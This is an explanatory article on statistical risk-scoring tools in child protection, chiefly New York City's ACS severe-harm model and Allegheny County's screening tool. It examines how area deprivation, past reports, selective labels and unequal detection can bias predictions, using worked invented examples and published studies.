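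A twelvefold gap between neighbourhoods would clearly help a model to predict care. But 59 of every 60 children in the most deprived neighbourhoods were not in care. The figures also describe neighbourhoods rather than families, because English councils did not routinely record parents' incomes. Bywaters and his colleagues pressed the government to collect that information. Without it, researchers cannot use the gradient to separate the risk of being poor from the risk of living among poor people. The gradient also measures what councils did, which may differ from what happened to children.

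The gradient also varies between ethnic groups. *Cuts Both Ways* (Webb, Bywaters and colleagues, 2020) found that deprivation was much more strongly linked to intervention for White British children than for children in several other groups. The same team had earlier found that Black children were more likely than White children to be in care overall, but less likely when both lived in the most deprived neighbourhoods. Asian children had low rates almost everywhere.

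A group can have a higher rate than another overall but a lower rate in the places where most of its children live. The invented figures below show how this happens. They give the number of children in care per 1,000 for two groups of 10,000 children each. In group A, 80% of children live in the better-off area, while in group B, 80% live in the deprived one.

| | Better-off area | Deprived area | Both areas |
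|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 12 | 3.2 |
| Group B | 4 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Prediction from area alone | 1.6 | 8.8 | |

Group B's overall rate is more than twice group A's, mainly because most of its children live in the deprived area. The bottom row shows that the predictions for group B are slightly too high in the deprived area and far too low in the better-off one, while those for group A are too low in the deprived area and too high in the better-off one. No single area weight can fit both groups, because a steeper weight would fit group A better and group B worse, and a flatter one would do the reverse.

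The statistical fix is to give each ethnic group its own area weight, but the model would then have to use ethnicity as a predictor, which many agencies avoid for legal and political reasons. Even with separate weights, the model would only fit past intervention more closely. If councils had missed some Asian children in danger, for example, a separate weight for Asian children would reproduce that omission.

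*Exploring Inequities in Child Welfare and Child Protection Services* (Bywaters, Brady and colleagues, 2015) compared equally deprived neighbourhoods under different councils. Children were more likely to be in care or on a child protection plan if the council's area was well off as a whole. The researchers called this the "inverse intervention law", after the "inverse care law", Dr Julian Tudor Hart's 1971 observation that good medical care tends to be scarcest where people need it most.

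One possible reason is that a well-off council has fewer poor neighbourhoods and can spend more on each case. Another is that staff may judge families against the local norm, so the same household stands out more in a rich district. Whatever the cause, a weight fitted to one council's records could be wrong for another, even if both used the same index and the children faced the same dangers.

### New York City's severe-harm model

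New York City's child-protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), has used a predictive model since May 2018 to rank open investigations so that a quality-assurance unit can check the ones at the top. The unit can review about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, according to the city's report on tools in use in 2025, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026). The model does not decide which reports to investigate, because ACS must investigate every report that the state hotline passes on (Butel, 2019, *Child Welfare Investigations and New York City Neighborhoods*).

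On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. The investigation's score is that of its highest-scoring child, as in Allegheny County. ACS calls the outcome "severe harm", which suggests more certainty about injury than the definition supports, because the outcome is still an agency's finding. The outcome is narrower than the AFST's target because it leaves out neglect, the allegation most closely tied to poverty. The prediction period has changed from the 18 months given in New York City's *2021 algorithmic tools reporting*.

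Most of what the public knows about the predictors comes from an internal technical audit, which ACS released after a records request. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* describes its contents. The model used 279 variables, among them:

- past involvement with ACS, including earlier injuries that caseworkers had found
- the number of calls about a child and their length in minutes
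- the mother's age, and the number and ages of the child's siblings
- the caretaker's physical and mental health
- the family's borough, zoning area and community district.

A critical 2026 article in Defector lists further items that caseworkers fill in, including the family's "financial resource management" and whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to meet a child's basic needs for food, clothing, shelter or medical care. A caseworker would therefore give the same answer for a parent who cannot afford food and one who refuses to provide it. The city's report specifies that the model uses only ACS's own data, which would rule out direct feeds from the benefit system, but a family's poverty can still affect the score through what its caseworker records.

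Unlike a deprivation index, which gives equally deprived areas the same value, the place variables let a model learn a separate pattern for each community district. That pattern may reflect a real local danger, a hospital that reports readily, or a field office that substantiates reports more often than others. This is the inverse intervention law on a smaller scale, since the records reflect the local office as well as the families.

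New York's 59 community districts are also large, averaging about 150,000 people, roughly a hundred times as many as one of England's small areas. Brooklyn's second district contains both the townhouses of Brooklyn Heights and several big public-housing estates. In a district this mixed, the ecological fallacy is a serious problem unless other variables correct for it.

The city's own reports do not indicate that two otherwise identical families could get different scores because they live in different districts. They describe the inputs as records of "prior and current child welfare involvement". This description is consistent with the audit, because a family's address is in its ACS file.

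### Which cases trained it

According to The Markup, ACS trained the model on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child, but a model also needs cases that did not. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019) describes an early version more fully. That version's data covered about 200,000 children in investigations that ended in those two years, and 5.7% of them had the predicted outcome.

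The city has since published two other sets of dates. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) gives April 2014 to April 2016, with 142,026 observations. ACS then retrained the model in 2025 on investigations from 2012 to 2022, using 815,284 observations for training and 205,241 for testing. ACS said it did so because changes in policy and practice meant the old data no longer matched new cases. It also wanted to score the growing number of families it was sending to CARES, its alternative to a standard investigation.

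The audit therefore seems to describe a model that ACS has replaced. The city's latest report does not list the new model's variables, so it is unclear whether they still include borough, zoning area and community district.

### What a flag leads to

A reviewer in the quality-assurance unit reads the file and looks for gaps in the required steps. If the reviewer finds any, the unit contacts the field office and follows up. A senior specialist may hold an "action meeting" and direct the investigators to interview relatives and other contacts, refer the family to services, or consult clinical experts or the agency's family-court lawyers.

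The tool can influence an investigation even though, as the city's report emphasises, it supports no decisions about services or interventions beyond choosing cases for review, and neither the unit nor the investigators see the scores. The unit reviews only cases near the top of the list, so its staff can infer that a case they receive ranked high. Their review can then change the investigation by prompting more interviews or a call to the lawyers, whoever makes the final decision.

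Extra checking could protect parents as well as children, for instance if a reviewer notices that nobody has spoken to a relative who could help. ACS has not studied whether the reviews tend to lead to more removals or fewer. Its spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, told The Markup that an experiment to measure their effect on cases was not feasible. A randomised trial might be hard to defend, but because the list is ranked and places are limited, ACS could more easily compare investigations that just made the cut with those that just missed it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the review, so a difference in later removals would be evidence of the review's effect, if there were enough cases near the cutoff.

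ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model has flagged a case. Washington (2025), in *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, interviewed 13 Black parents who had dealt with the agency, and only two knew that it used algorithms.

### What the audit found

The audit accepted that most flags would be wrong. So few children suffer severe harm, it explained, that predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". Weiner and Chor's figures for the early version show how this happens. They gave an example of a threshold that flagged about 15% of children, caught half of those with the outcome and wrongly flagged 12% of the rest. For every 1,000 children, that means:

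| | Later finding of severe harm | No later finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29 | 113 | 142 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 830 | 858 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

About one in five flagged children had a later finding, compared with one in 18 of all the children. ACS's reviewers look at a smaller share of cases, from nearer the top of the list, so the proportion with a later finding is probably somewhat higher among the cases they review, though still less than one in two according to the audit. That is a respectable result for choosing which files to double-check, but a poor basis for conclusions about a particular parent.

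The audit also found that the model was better at picking out past cases that had ended in harm than the criteria ACS had used before, such as a child under one or a caretaker with a history of drug or alcohol abuse. This is the strongest part of ACS's defence, because reviewers have to choose cases somehow, and crude rules make mistakes too. But it does not justify including the place variables, because a model without them might also have beaten the old criteria. Neither the city's reports nor The Markup's article gives the accuracy of such a model.

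According to Defector, the audit "found substantial variation across race/ethnic groups". ACS attributed this partly to real differences between the groups and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases". It acknowledged that some families are investigated at disproportionate rates and that the training data probably contained those biases. Neither article gives the size of the variation or makes clear whether it was in the scores, the errors or the outcome itself, which would call for different remedies.

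Weiner and Chor's slides list the child's race, community district and county among the roughly 200 predictors in the early version of the model. The model did not use race directly by the time ACS audited it, so ACS had evidently removed race but kept geography. ACS acknowledged in the audit that geography may act as a partial proxy for race. New York is so segregated that a model can infer some information about a child's race from the address.

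In *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) reached a similar conclusion about an ACS model used in preventive services, naming ZIP code, service use and case history as proxies. The study drew on more than 1,200 pages of records and repeated interviews with 12 Black parents. It is good evidence of what ACS built and how parents experienced the agency, but it cannot show how much a ZIP code changes a score.

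Kaufman acknowledged that "no predictive tool is entirely free from bias". She defended ACS by saying that the model uses current as well as past data so that it does not rely only on historical patterns, that audits check whether it performs similarly for every racial and ethnic group, and that staff make all the decisions. She also pointed out that few cases end in removal.

The first of these arguments is a weak defence of using the place variables, because a family's present address is current data but its weight still comes from past cases. The check on performance is useful, but it compares the scores with ACS's own findings, so a model that reproduces investigators' decisions will pass even if they substantiate allegations too readily in some districts. Jenna Lauter of the New York Civil Liberties Union also told The Markup that ACS has offices in some neighbourhoods and not others,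 and that the closer watch on those places skews the data.

Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. The journalist Todd Feathers filed a records request for ACS's accuracy studies in May 2021 (*Child welfare predictive analytics systems*, Feathers, 2021). After many extensions, the agency released 12 documents and withheld other records as internal material.

### Where area data could help

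The argument for area data is that some dangers are local. A family's file may not mention damp housing, a drug market on the corner or a lack of nearby childcare, any of which could make it harder to keep a child safe. Suppose we change the earlier example so that the harm rate for poor families is 7% in the first area and 5% in the second. A model using only the fact that a family was poor would estimate its risk at 6.6%, the average for the 500 poor families. Adding the area would correct the estimate for both groups.

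A developer can test for this by fitting the model with and without the area variables and comparing the accuracy of the two versions on cases held back from training. If accuracy barely changes, the agency has little reason to keep variables that penalise families for their address. If accuracy improves, the result is harder to interpret. The area variables may reflect local danger, or they may reflect neighbours, police officers and teachers who report more readily, and either would improve the prediction of recorded maltreatment.

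Even if living in a deprived neighbourhood itself raises the risk of maltreatment, that is an awkward reason to investigate one family rather than another. Parents did not cause the damp housing or the local drug market, and they usually cannot afford to move. The same information is a much better reason to repair the housing or open a nursery, neither of which requires scoring individual families.

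ACS already has one tool of this kind, which since July 2024 has forecast the number of open investigations in each borough over the next 12 months. ACS uses the forecasts to decide where to send newly trained staff. Defector objects that the agency is turning whole neighbourhoods into "heat maps" of future abuse. But the published forecasts cover entire boroughs, and Brooklyn alone has more than 2.5 million people. Because ACS must investigate every report the state hotline sends it, extra staff in a borough mainly mean fewer cases for each worker. However, the forecasts predict investigations rather than harm, so they would be a poor guide to where children are most in danger.

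Area data can also be used to decide where to offer help. From 1999, England's Sure Start programme set up services for young children in deprived neighbourhoods, open to every local family with a child under five, whatever its income. In the first worked example, a service like this in the poorer area would be available to 36 of the 60 families that harm a child, without anyone having to predict which they are. The 600 better-off families there would lose nothing from the offer, whereas an area-based risk score would expose them to more suspicion. The service would miss the other 24 families that harm a child, including six poor ones, because they live in the better-off area.

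## Earlier child-protection contact, and the outcome the model learns

An earlier report to child protection seems a much better predictor than a neighbourhood poverty rate, because it concerns the family itself and usually how someone treated a child. But it is also a record of the agency's past attention, and the outcome the model learns to predict, such as placement, depends on the same agency's decisions. If officials watch some families more closely than others, that can affect both the predictors and the outcome.

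### What the tool counts

Of the 126 predictors in version 2 of the AFST, 31 describe earlier contact with child protection. They come from the variable list that Vaithianathan and colleagues published in 2019:

| What the variables count | Number of variables | Period | Whose history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 7 | Past 90, 365 or 548 days, or ever | The child, other children, alleged perpetrators, other people |
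| Allegations, in total or by type | 8 | Past year (total) or ever (by type) | The child |
| Substantiated allegations | 2 | Past 90 or 365 days | Other children |
| Opened cases | 8 | Past 180, 365 or 548 days | Everyone named in the report |
| Placements | 6 | Now, or past 180, 365 or 548 days | The child |

The periods overlap, so a report made about the child 60 days ago adds one to the child's 90-day, 365-day and 548-day counts. It also sets an "any earlier report" variable to 1. After a year and a half, the report drops out of all three counts. But "any earlier report" has no time limit, and neither do the seven variables that count earlier reports by type of allegation, such as medical neglect or a caregiver's substance abuse. A report about a two-year-old can therefore still affect the score when the child is 15.

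State law requires the county to erase CPS reports, which allege abuse or severe neglect, after a period that depends partly on what investigators found. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services documents mention no such rule for the less serious GPS reports, so the records kept longest may be mainly GPS reports.

The developers tested how well the number of past reports alone predicts placement. They flagged every report in which a child or adult had been the subject of at least two others in the past year. This flagged 21% of reports, and 15% of the children in them went into placement within two years, compared with 9% of all children. Among the 21% of reports that the first version of the model ranked highest, the figure was 27%. Past reports help to predict placement, but on their own they do much worse than the full model.

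### Reports that found nothing

Only two of the 31 variables require a finding of maltreatment, and both describe other children in the report. No variable records whether investigators substantiated or dismissed an earlier report about the child being scored. Fifteen variables count reports or allegations regardless of the outcome. The variables for opened cases and placements partly make up for this, because those steps are more likely to follow a serious report.

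Most reports end without a finding of abuse or neglect. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of how hotline screeners use a risk model, notes that agencies keep records of screened-out reports even though nobody investigates them. It cites older national figures in which agencies screened in 56% of reports and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those, or roughly nine of every 100 reports received.

Suppose a father in a custody dispute phones the hotline three times in a year to accuse the mother, and screeners dismiss every call. When a teacher later reports a bruise, the child's count of reports over the previous 365 days is three. Another child's count would also be three if a doctor, a teacher and a neighbour had each reported neglect and investigators had confirmed every report.

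Still, a dismissed report is weak evidence that a child is safe. Screeners had dismissed the reports on 10 of the 21 Allegheny children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a report. A tool that ignored such reports would lose some real warnings, but a count of past reports gives a missed warning and a malicious call the same value. Caseworkers seem to sense this problem. Wildeman found that when they disagreed with a score, they tended to blame the algorithm's emphasis on historical data and its lack of information about the family's circumstances.

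### Latent and observed risk

The AFST's developers recognised from the start that they could not model harm directly. Their 2017 methodology distinguished the risk that researchers can observe from a child's "latent" risk, which is the chance that the child will come to harm if the agency does nothing. To model latent risk, the developers would have needed a set of reported children whom the county had then left alone for two years, with no investigations, services or placements. Hospital researchers can sometimes approximate this by studying discharged patients who receive no follow-up care.

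No child-protection agency has such data. Allegheny County had screened in about half of the children in its records, and what happened to each child afterwards depended partly on whether they were screened in. The developers wrote that, as a result, some of the risk factors they could identify reflected latent risk and others reflected past screening decisions.

Each of the two models made a prediction conditional on the county's screening decision. One estimated the chance of another report if the county screened the child out, and the other estimated the chance of placement if it screened the child in. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) accordingly describes the county's model as an estimate of whether an investigation will end in placement.

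*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that are impossible to observe from those that are merely hard to collect. Maltreatment is a bit of both. A broken arm leaves a medical record, but much neglect happens out of sight, and people disagree about where it begins. Developers therefore use events that agencies record, all of which depend on someone acting. A new report needs a caller, and a placement needs a caseworker and a judge. Substantiation needs an investigator, and an agency may not investigate some groups of families at all. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, describes an agency that formally investigated only the families on its high-risk track. A family on the low-risk track could not have a substantiated finding, even if a child was being maltreated.

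Developers don't always choose to predict the event closest to harm. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national child-welfare model in Latin America. The model's developers had tested five possible targets and chose entry into a programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict that best. Dinh (2021), in *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models*, reports that higher accuracy was also one reason the designers of an American tool for newborns chose placement. Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a target because the predictors come largely from official records, so they may well predict an official decision better than they predict what happens in a home.

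### Equal harm, unequal records

A short formula shows what can go wrong:

r = h × d + f

Here r is the share of children with a recorded finding, h is the share who suffer harm, d is the chance that the agency detects the harm, and f is the share of all children with a false finding. The recorded rate equals the harm rate times the chance of detection, plus the rate of false findings.

In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 children, and 10% of the children in each group suffer harm. For simplicity, the example assumes no false findings. The agency detects 30% of the harm in group A and 60% in group B, perhaps because more of the adults around group B are required to report what they see.

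| | Children harmed | Chance of detection | Children with a record | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 30% | 30 | 3% |
| Group B | 100 | 60% | 60 | 6% |

A model trained on these records will predict twice the risk for children in group B, although the harm is equal. Even without group membership as an input, it can reproduce this difference through any predictor that is more common in group B, such as a Medicaid birth or a poor ZIP code. False findings can widen the gap further. If they affect 1% of children in group A and 3% in group B, the recorded rates become 4% and 9%.

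The usual checks will not catch this error. The model's predictions of 3% and 6% match the rates in the agency's records, so it is perfectly calibrated to them. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) makes the general point that a model can pass a fairness test on a recorded outcome while inheriting all the bias in that outcome. More data from the same agency wouldn't help either, because it would only make the estimates of 3% and 6% more precise.

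Dinh writes the recorded outcome as the true outcome plus an error. The error does this kind of damage when the predictors can predict it, because the model then learns the error along with the true outcome. An error unrelated to the predictors averages out, and if the agency overstates every child's risk by the same amount, the ranking of children stays the same.

The records alone cannot show whether this has happened, because the recorded rates would also be 3% and 6% if the agency detected 60% of harm in both groups and children in group B suffered twice as much of it.

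### When one record leads to another

Suppose that in a second year harm again affects 10% of the children in each group, and that children harmed last year are no more or less likely than others to be harmed this year. The first year affects the second only because families with a record are watched more closely. Such a family now has a caseworker, or a school that has been told to keep an eye on the child, and this raises the chance of detection by 20 percentage points.

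| | Harm rate | Chance of detection | Recorded rate in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, no earlier record | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Group A, earlier record | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Group B, no earlier record | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Group B, earlier record | 10% | 80% | 8% |

An earlier record now predicts a later one in both groups, even though it contains no information about harm. A developer who tested the variable would find that it improves accuracy and would keep it. A child in group B with an earlier record would appear to face nearly three times the risk of a child in group A without one.

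The gap between the groups as a whole barely changes. Group A goes from 30 recorded children to about 31 and group B from 60 to about 61, because so few families already had a record. The gap grows faster once the agency acts on the scores. If it has a fixed number of investigators and moves some of them towards high scorers, detection might fall to 25% in group A and rise to 70% in group B. The recorded rates would then be 2.5% and 7%, and a model retrained on them would learn that group B faces 2.8 times group A's risk.

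Real families differ in that past maltreatment does tend to predict future maltreatment. An earlier report therefore partly reflects danger to the child and partly reflects the attention the family received, in unknown proportions. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of that attention. It analysed caseworkers' notes from an agency in the American Midwest and found that caseworkers monitored parents too closely and gave them little say in decisions. But all of those families were already in the child-protection system, so the notes cannot show how many extra reports the attention caused.

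In Allegheny County, 45% of the children screened in were reported again within two years, compared with 53% of those screened out. This seems to contradict the idea that investigations simply lead to more reports. However, the two groups differed from the start, and once a family has a caseworker, a worried teacher may call the caseworker instead of the hotline.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a hotline worker screens out a report, nobody learns what an investigation would have found. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem: an earlier human decision determines which cases have a known outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) express it in symbols in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. An agency wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome Y for a family with characteristics X, but it can estimate only P(Y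 = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability for such families that a worker decided to investigate.

The extra condition matters when workers know things that are not recorded in the database. Suppose that 100 reports name a parent with a recent jail term. In 40 of them the caller describes something alarming, and screeners investigate only those 40. Half of the 40 lead to a placement, so the model learns a risk of 50% for such parents. If only 10% of the other 60 would have led to a placement, the true average risk for all 100 is 26%. The model would still assign a 50% risk to the next parent with a recent jail term, however mild the call.

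Vaithianathan and colleagues trained version 2 on 45,801 records of children in screened-in reports and left out about 36,000 records of children in screened-out reports, although the tool scores both. But they reduced the problem by adding 14 variables for the type of allegation in the current call, which version 1 did not use.

De-Arteaga and colleagues checked how serious the problem was, using Allegheny hotline reports from 2010 to 2014. They trained one model to predict whether a worker would screen in a report and another to predict placement. When the first model confidently predicted a screen-out, the second usually predicted a low risk of placement too. That is fairly reassuring, although there were few such reports. In a partly simulated dataset, where they knew that the confident screen-outs were correct, the placement model got many of those cases wrong. The agreement between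 the models would not be reassuring if screeners and caseworkers tended to make the same mistakes, a possibility the researchers left for later work.

An agency's decision can also change the outcome. If the agency investigates a family, arranges addiction treatment and so prevents a crisis, the training data will contain an addicted parent and no bad outcome. A model may then learn that such families are safe, although they are safe only with help. This makes some families whom the agency helped look less risky than they are, which is the opposite of the effect of closer scrutiny.

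In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) measured this effect on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. They built two models to predict another report within six months. The standard model learned from all the calls. The second learned only from screened-out calls, so it estimated what would happen if the county did not investigate. The standard model looked better when judged against what actually happened. Coston and colleagues then also estimated what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. On that test, the second model was more accurate and the standard model underestimated risk.

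The difference was large for the most serious cases. If each model screened in half of all calls, the standard model would have screened in just over half of the children who went into placement, while the second would have screened in 73%. These results rest on the untestable assumption that the data include everything that influenced both the screeners' decisions and the chance of another report.

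Coston and colleagues wanted to predict what happens without an investigation. They could not use placement as their target because it happens only after an investigation. They had to use new reports instead, which depend more than any other outcome on who is watching the family.

### Why the county dropped its re-referral model

The repeat-report model in version 1 of the AFST, which its developers called the re-referral model, had the same weakness. Vaithianathan and colleagues gave several reasons for leaving it out of version 2.

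A high re-referral score did not necessarily indicate serious abuse. The child could be caught up in a custody dispute, or in another situation that led people to call repeatedly about the same thing. Screeners also became less convinced over time that the calls with high re-referral scores were the ones that needed investigating. When the team compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added no information beyond what the placement model already provided.

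The remaining reason was race. The team wrote that the initial report was more racially disproportionate than any later step, up to and including placement. A model that predicts future reports therefore tends to flag too many Black children.

Changes in the law can also alter the outcome a model predicts. In late 2014 Pennsylvania changed its definitions of maltreatment and required more people to report it, and the number of reports rose. The re-referral model's AUC was 0.68 for children reported in early 2014, whose follow-up period extended past the change, compared with 0.73 overall. The placement model showed no similar drop. The developers speculated that the new law had less effect on an outcome as extreme as foster care.

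Version 2 no longer has re-referral as a target, but it still uses 15 counts of past reports and allegations as predictors, and these carry the same racial disproportion. The change limits their influence, because a past report now affects the score only to the extent that it helps predict placement. How much protection this gives depends on whether placement is itself a fair measure of danger.

### The check against hospital records

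The developers wrote in 2019 that there were "valid concerns" that models like theirs predict how the system will respond to a family instead of the true risk to the child. To address these concerns, they compared the scores with records that the child-protection agency had not produced.

For version 1, a third party matched reported children to patients at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh by name, date of birth and Social Security number. Most children in the county, rich or poor, use this hospital, so the comparison largely avoids the gap in data on privately paid care. About a quarter of the children had visited its emergency department or stayed as inpatients. Among children whose highest score was 20, 3.14% had been to the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those whose highest score was 1. The figures for accidental falls were much closer, at 5.25% and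 3.79%.

This contrast is the best evidence in the developers' favour. If high-scoring families simply went to hospital more often, they should also have had many more visits for falls. But the figures included visits from both before and after the report. An assault can prompt a report, which can raise the child's next score, so part of the pattern may be due to injuries leading to higher scores.

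For version 2, the team reused the hospital data and also looked only at visits that came after a report. They compared flagged children, whose reports met the high-risk test, with all other reported children, and expressed the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and a ratio of 1 means the groups do not differ. If 10% of unflagged children later had an injury visit, a ratio of 1.73 would mean that about 16% of flagged children did.

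| Hospital visit after a report | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The team used cancer as a placebo test because maltreatment does not cause it, so a score that measures danger from parents should be unrelated to it. The ratio for all children was 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.61. This interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no relationship. The team concluded that the tool was "accurately identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only".

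The word "only" is too strong. Among non-Black children, the cancer ratio was 1.68 (interval 1.16 to 2.43), so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. It was also slightly higher than their ratio for abusive injury. Cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, but the placebo test failed for more than half of the records, so it cannot rule out that flagged children differ in some other way, such as how often they use this hospital.

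Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*. Agencies tend to step in once they consider a family high-risk, which could distort any link between the score and later injuries. Good services would prevent injuries and make the tool look worse than it is, while a caseworker who insists on medical checks would produce more hospital visits and make it look better.

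The developers also compared the scores with deaths and near-deaths. For version 2, each one-point rise in a child's score was associated with 0.074 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children, counting only those more than 50 days after the report. The relationship was statistically clear, but it would be a poor basis for judging a single family. In the earlier data, 21 reports came before a death or near-death. The team could calculate version 1 placement scores for 18 of them, and nine of those scored 15 or more.

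Together, these checks are good evidence against the strongest form of the criticism, that the score measures only official habits. They are much weaker evidence about unequal detection. A score can rank children correctly within group A and within group B, and so rise with injuries in both, while still giving group B twice its true risk. Testing for this requires comparing children who have the same score but come from groups that officials watch more closely and groups they watch less closely. Hospital visits are also a poor measure of neglect, which makes up most of the agencies' findings and often involves no injury.

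*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) found that the score was more sensitive to the risks facing white children, and suggested that the system may be under-protecting them. The same pattern would also appear if the system intervened too readily in Black families, because more of the Black children flagged would then be in no particular danger.

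### Whether placement means the same thing for every child

Dinh made the kind of comparison that the hospital check lacked. The tool in Dinh's study scores newborns by their chance of placement before age three, and its three tiers of service match those of Allegheny County's Hello Baby. The data covered 48,034 Black and white children born between 2012 and 2015. Dinh measured severe maltreatment by deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment, which the tool's designers called "sensitive deaths".

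Dinh used the tool's predictions to estimate each child's risk of placement and risk of a sensitive death, separately for Black and white children, and then compared the two risks. In both groups, children with a higher risk of placement also had a higher risk of death, so placement was a meaningful measure. But the link was stronger for white children. Among children very likely to be placed, white children had a higher risk of death than Black children, and among those unlikely to be placed, they had a lower one. A tool that predicted placement perfectly would therefore still rank children incorrectly by their risk of death.

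Obermeyer and colleagues found the same kind of problem in an American healthcare algorithm in 2019. The algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their medical need, and it predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness. Dinh suggests that something similar happens with placement, and cites research in which caseworkers removed Black children at a lower level of risk than white children. If so, placement exaggerates the danger to Black children.

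The result is suggestive but not conclusive. Only about six in every 1,000 children in the jurisdiction died from any cause, so the curves for sensitive deaths are based on few cases, especially at the highest scores. Many fatal accidents have nothing to do with maltreatment. Dinh could not check how officials had classified the deaths, or retrain the model to predict them. However, one of the dissertation's two supervisors, Rhema Vaithianathan, led the team that built the AFST, so the finding does not come from a hostile outsider. A lower threshold for removing poor children would distort the target in the same way, but Dinh could not look for one because the data contained no measure of income.

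## Whether poverty signals harm to children or closer scrutiny

In the New Zealand data, children whose families had claimed a benefit by age two were about nine times as likely as other children to have an official finding of maltreatment by age five. There are three competing explanations for gaps like this. Poverty may cause more harm, because parents may be unable to afford food or childcare, and constant worry about money can leave them depressed or short-tempered. Officials may have more contact with poor families and report them more readily, which researchers call surveillance bias. Or the law may treat some effects of poverty, such as an unheated flat, as neglect.

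| Explanation | What we should see if it were the only one |
|---|---|
| More harm | Poor children also suffer more in data that no child-protection agency collected, and extra money reduces injuries and deaths |
| More scrutiny | The gap disappears in such data, and reported children from poor homes are in less danger than reported children from better-off homes |
| Legal definition | The gap is large for neglect of food, clothing and housing, and absent for physical abuse |

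All three explanations can be true at once, and under each of them, giving money to poor families should reduce reports. The money buys food, makes parents less anxious, and lets a family stop visiting the food bank where a volunteer might have reported it. A fall in reports is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation over the others. Injuries, deaths and parents' own accounts are more useful because they depend less on who is watching.

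### Twice the odds of a report

*Longitudinal Understanding of Child Maltreatment Report Risks* (Kim, Drake and Jonson-Reid, 2020) followed two groups of children in St. Louis from 1995 to 2009. One was 2,111 children who had been reported to child protection by age three. The other was 1,923 children who had not been reported by that age but whose families had received cash welfare. For each year of a child's life, the study estimated the odds of a new report, adjusting for the child's age, race, health and behaviour, the parents' arrests and other records.

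In years when a family was on welfare, the odds of a report were 2.32 times as high in the first group and 2.08 times as high in the second. Few children are reported in any one year, so these odds mean a report was roughly twice as likely.

Most of these families were on welfare when the study began, so it mainly compares families who were still claiming with families who had stopped. People usually leave welfare because their income has risen. Kim and colleagues call welfare receipt a "crude proxy" for a family's economic position. The study also measured reports of maltreatment rather than confirmed harm, so the doubled odds fit all three explanations.

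Past receipt mattered much less than current receipt. Among families who had left welfare, each extra tenth of the child's life spent on it raised the odds of a report by 8% in one group and 12% in the other. Among families still claiming, the length of time on welfare made no detectable difference. If the same is true in Pittsburgh, a permanent marker such as the AFST's Medicaid-birth variable is a poor measure of how a family is managing now.

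### Harm outside the agencies' records

The US government has tried to count maltreated children whom child-protection agencies never hear about. The *Fourth National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect (NIS–4)* (Sedlak, Mettenburg and colleagues, 2010) combined agency records from 2005 and 2006 with reports from "sentinels", professionals such as teachers, nurses and police officers. The sentinels described every child they believed to be maltreated, whether or not they had told the authorities, and the researchers applied the same definitions to every case. Agencies had investigated only about a third of the children who met the stricter definition, which required actual harm.

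By that definition, children in poor households suffered maltreatment at more than five times the rate of other children. They were about three times as likely to suffer abuse and seven times as likely to suffer neglect. The study counted a household as poor if its income was under $15,000 a year, if the parents had not finished high school, or if anyone in it received benefits such as TANF or food stamps.

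Agencies' habits alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because it also appears among children the agencies had not investigated. But sentinels may be quicker to recognise neglect in a poor home. They also worked mostly in schools, hospitals and public or charitable services, so they missed some cases that private doctors and therapists see.

Surveys can bypass professionals by asking people about their own experiences. *Poverty and Child Neglect* (Jones Harden and Berger, 2025), a research review for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, cites several surveys in which the income gap in self-reported maltreatment resembles the gap in official records.

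Another test is to follow children after a report. If officials report poor families too readily, many of the poor children they report will be in no particular danger, and reported poor children should do better on average than reported children from better-off homes. Jonson-Reid, Drake and Kohl tried this in 2009 with records from St. Louis and found instead that children who were both poor and reported had worse outcomes than children who were only poor or only reported. The researchers concluded that so many poor children were in the system mainly because of greater need, not class bias.

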